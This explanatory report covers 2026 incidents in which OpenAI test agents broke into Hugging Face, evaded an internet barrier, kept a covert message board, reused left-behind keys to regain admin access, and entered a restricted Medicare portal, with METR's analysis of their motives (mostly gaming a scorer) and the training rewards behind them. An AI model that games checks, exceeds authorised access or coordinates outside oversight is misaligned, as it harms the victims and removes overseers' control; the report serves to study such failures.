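OpenAI (2026) first said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR came to a somewhat different view after reading the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings. They didn't submit the strings because they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, and they hoped Hugging Face would have information about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

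METR classified the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. Most had several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
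| Helping other agents | 21 |

Survival isn't on the list, and some agents took risks that were likely to end their own runs so that others could learn something. One agent had already concluded that it would probably fail its task when other agents urged it to finish early as an experiment. Although it still had a very large budget left, it reasoned "Sacrifice rational" and agreed.

This supports only half of Omohundro's prediction. The agents pursued access and resources as a means to an unrelated goal, and they broke into other machines. But they didn't try to keep themselves running. Part of the reason may be that each run was going to end anyway, and an agent with a hopeless task had no reason to continue. An agent with a job lasting years might behave differently.

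As far as OpenAI has reported, no agent copied its weights or set up another copy of itself. OpenAI had started all the agents involved. Some of them had considerable control over machines at a company that stores thousands of open-weight models, so they might have been able to install one of those models there. There is no report that any tried.

The group outlasted its individual members without any of them copying itself. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. The group could continue this way only as long as OpenAI kept launching new agents.

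METR's account has weaknesses. It focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note. The records were so long that METR had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled its researchers. The researchers didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the counts in the table are approximate.

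### How the break-in ended

Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then most of the agents had stopped running, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the 17,000 events in its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack code. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

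When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it assumed that an attacker was using an AI model but didn't know which one. OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer worried about its own data. It didn't find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, after an alert about its own systems. It stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July it had shut down the internal model behind most of the attack and restricted access to its weights.

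This fits METR's conclusion from the spring quite well. The agents' activity continued after a routine clean-up in early July, when OpenAI erased the message board and a new one appeared within two days, but a determined effort to shut it down succeeded. OpenAI had launched the agents on purpose, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but the company didn't know what they were doing and noticed a week later than the victim did.

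OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without looking at the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the main model. OpenAI had also trained this model to be unusually persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to end up on the message board.

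The developer never granted this independence, but it accidentally rewarded something close to it. The restraint argument assumes that developers choose what their systems may do, but they have much less direct control over what training teaches those systems to attempt.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and became public two months after it. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task when it got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The task called for health data but didn't authorise the agent to enter restricted parts of a government website.

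An OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. There is no report that the agent copied itself. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (2026) describes officials as furious about the delay.

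OpenAI's agents had also used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). None of these cases appears to have involved an agent copying itself onto a stranger's computer, since that would surely have been the headline.

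Nineteen cases is few compared with the millions of tasks OpenAI's agents carry out, but the true number is probably higher. Most of these cases happened before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI was still finding others when it reviewed its records afterwards. The Medicare case went unreported for almost three months even though it involved a government. An agent's misbehavior on a less important website might never become known.

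### Did OpenAI bring this on itself?

Some people saw the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, said it was a reason not to make AI models smarter. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that others were unimpressed, arguing that OpenAI should not have been surprised because it had deliberately turned off some safeguards and told its models to hack.

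The sceptics are right that the test was unusual. OpenAI later gave its models the same tasks with the harness and instructions that its customers get, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. It also tested the automatic reviewer it offers customers, using records from the incident, and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An ordinary user's agent is therefore much less likely to do anything like this, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once still faces some risk.

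But the missing safeguards don't explain the most worrying part, which is that the agents got past the barrier to the internet and ignored instructions limiting each of them to one flaw. OpenAI had removed the filters so that its agents would attack the software it assigned them, but it had kept both of these restrictions. In May, the first agent to leave a message had been looking for a protein database file during training, which had nothing to do with hacking.

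Sceptics also point out that alarming stories can be good for business. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that OpenAI has always talked about how dangerous its models are, and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. That financial interest is a good reason to be wary when the company uses words like "unprecedented", but a weaker reason to doubt the events, because Hugging Face had described the break-in five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was responsible.

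OpenAI wasn't always eager to publicize such incidents, either. According to Fortune, two members of Congress wrote to the company after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI had refused to answer. If OpenAI had wanted the publicity, it could have told them about the Medicare portal as soon as it knew.
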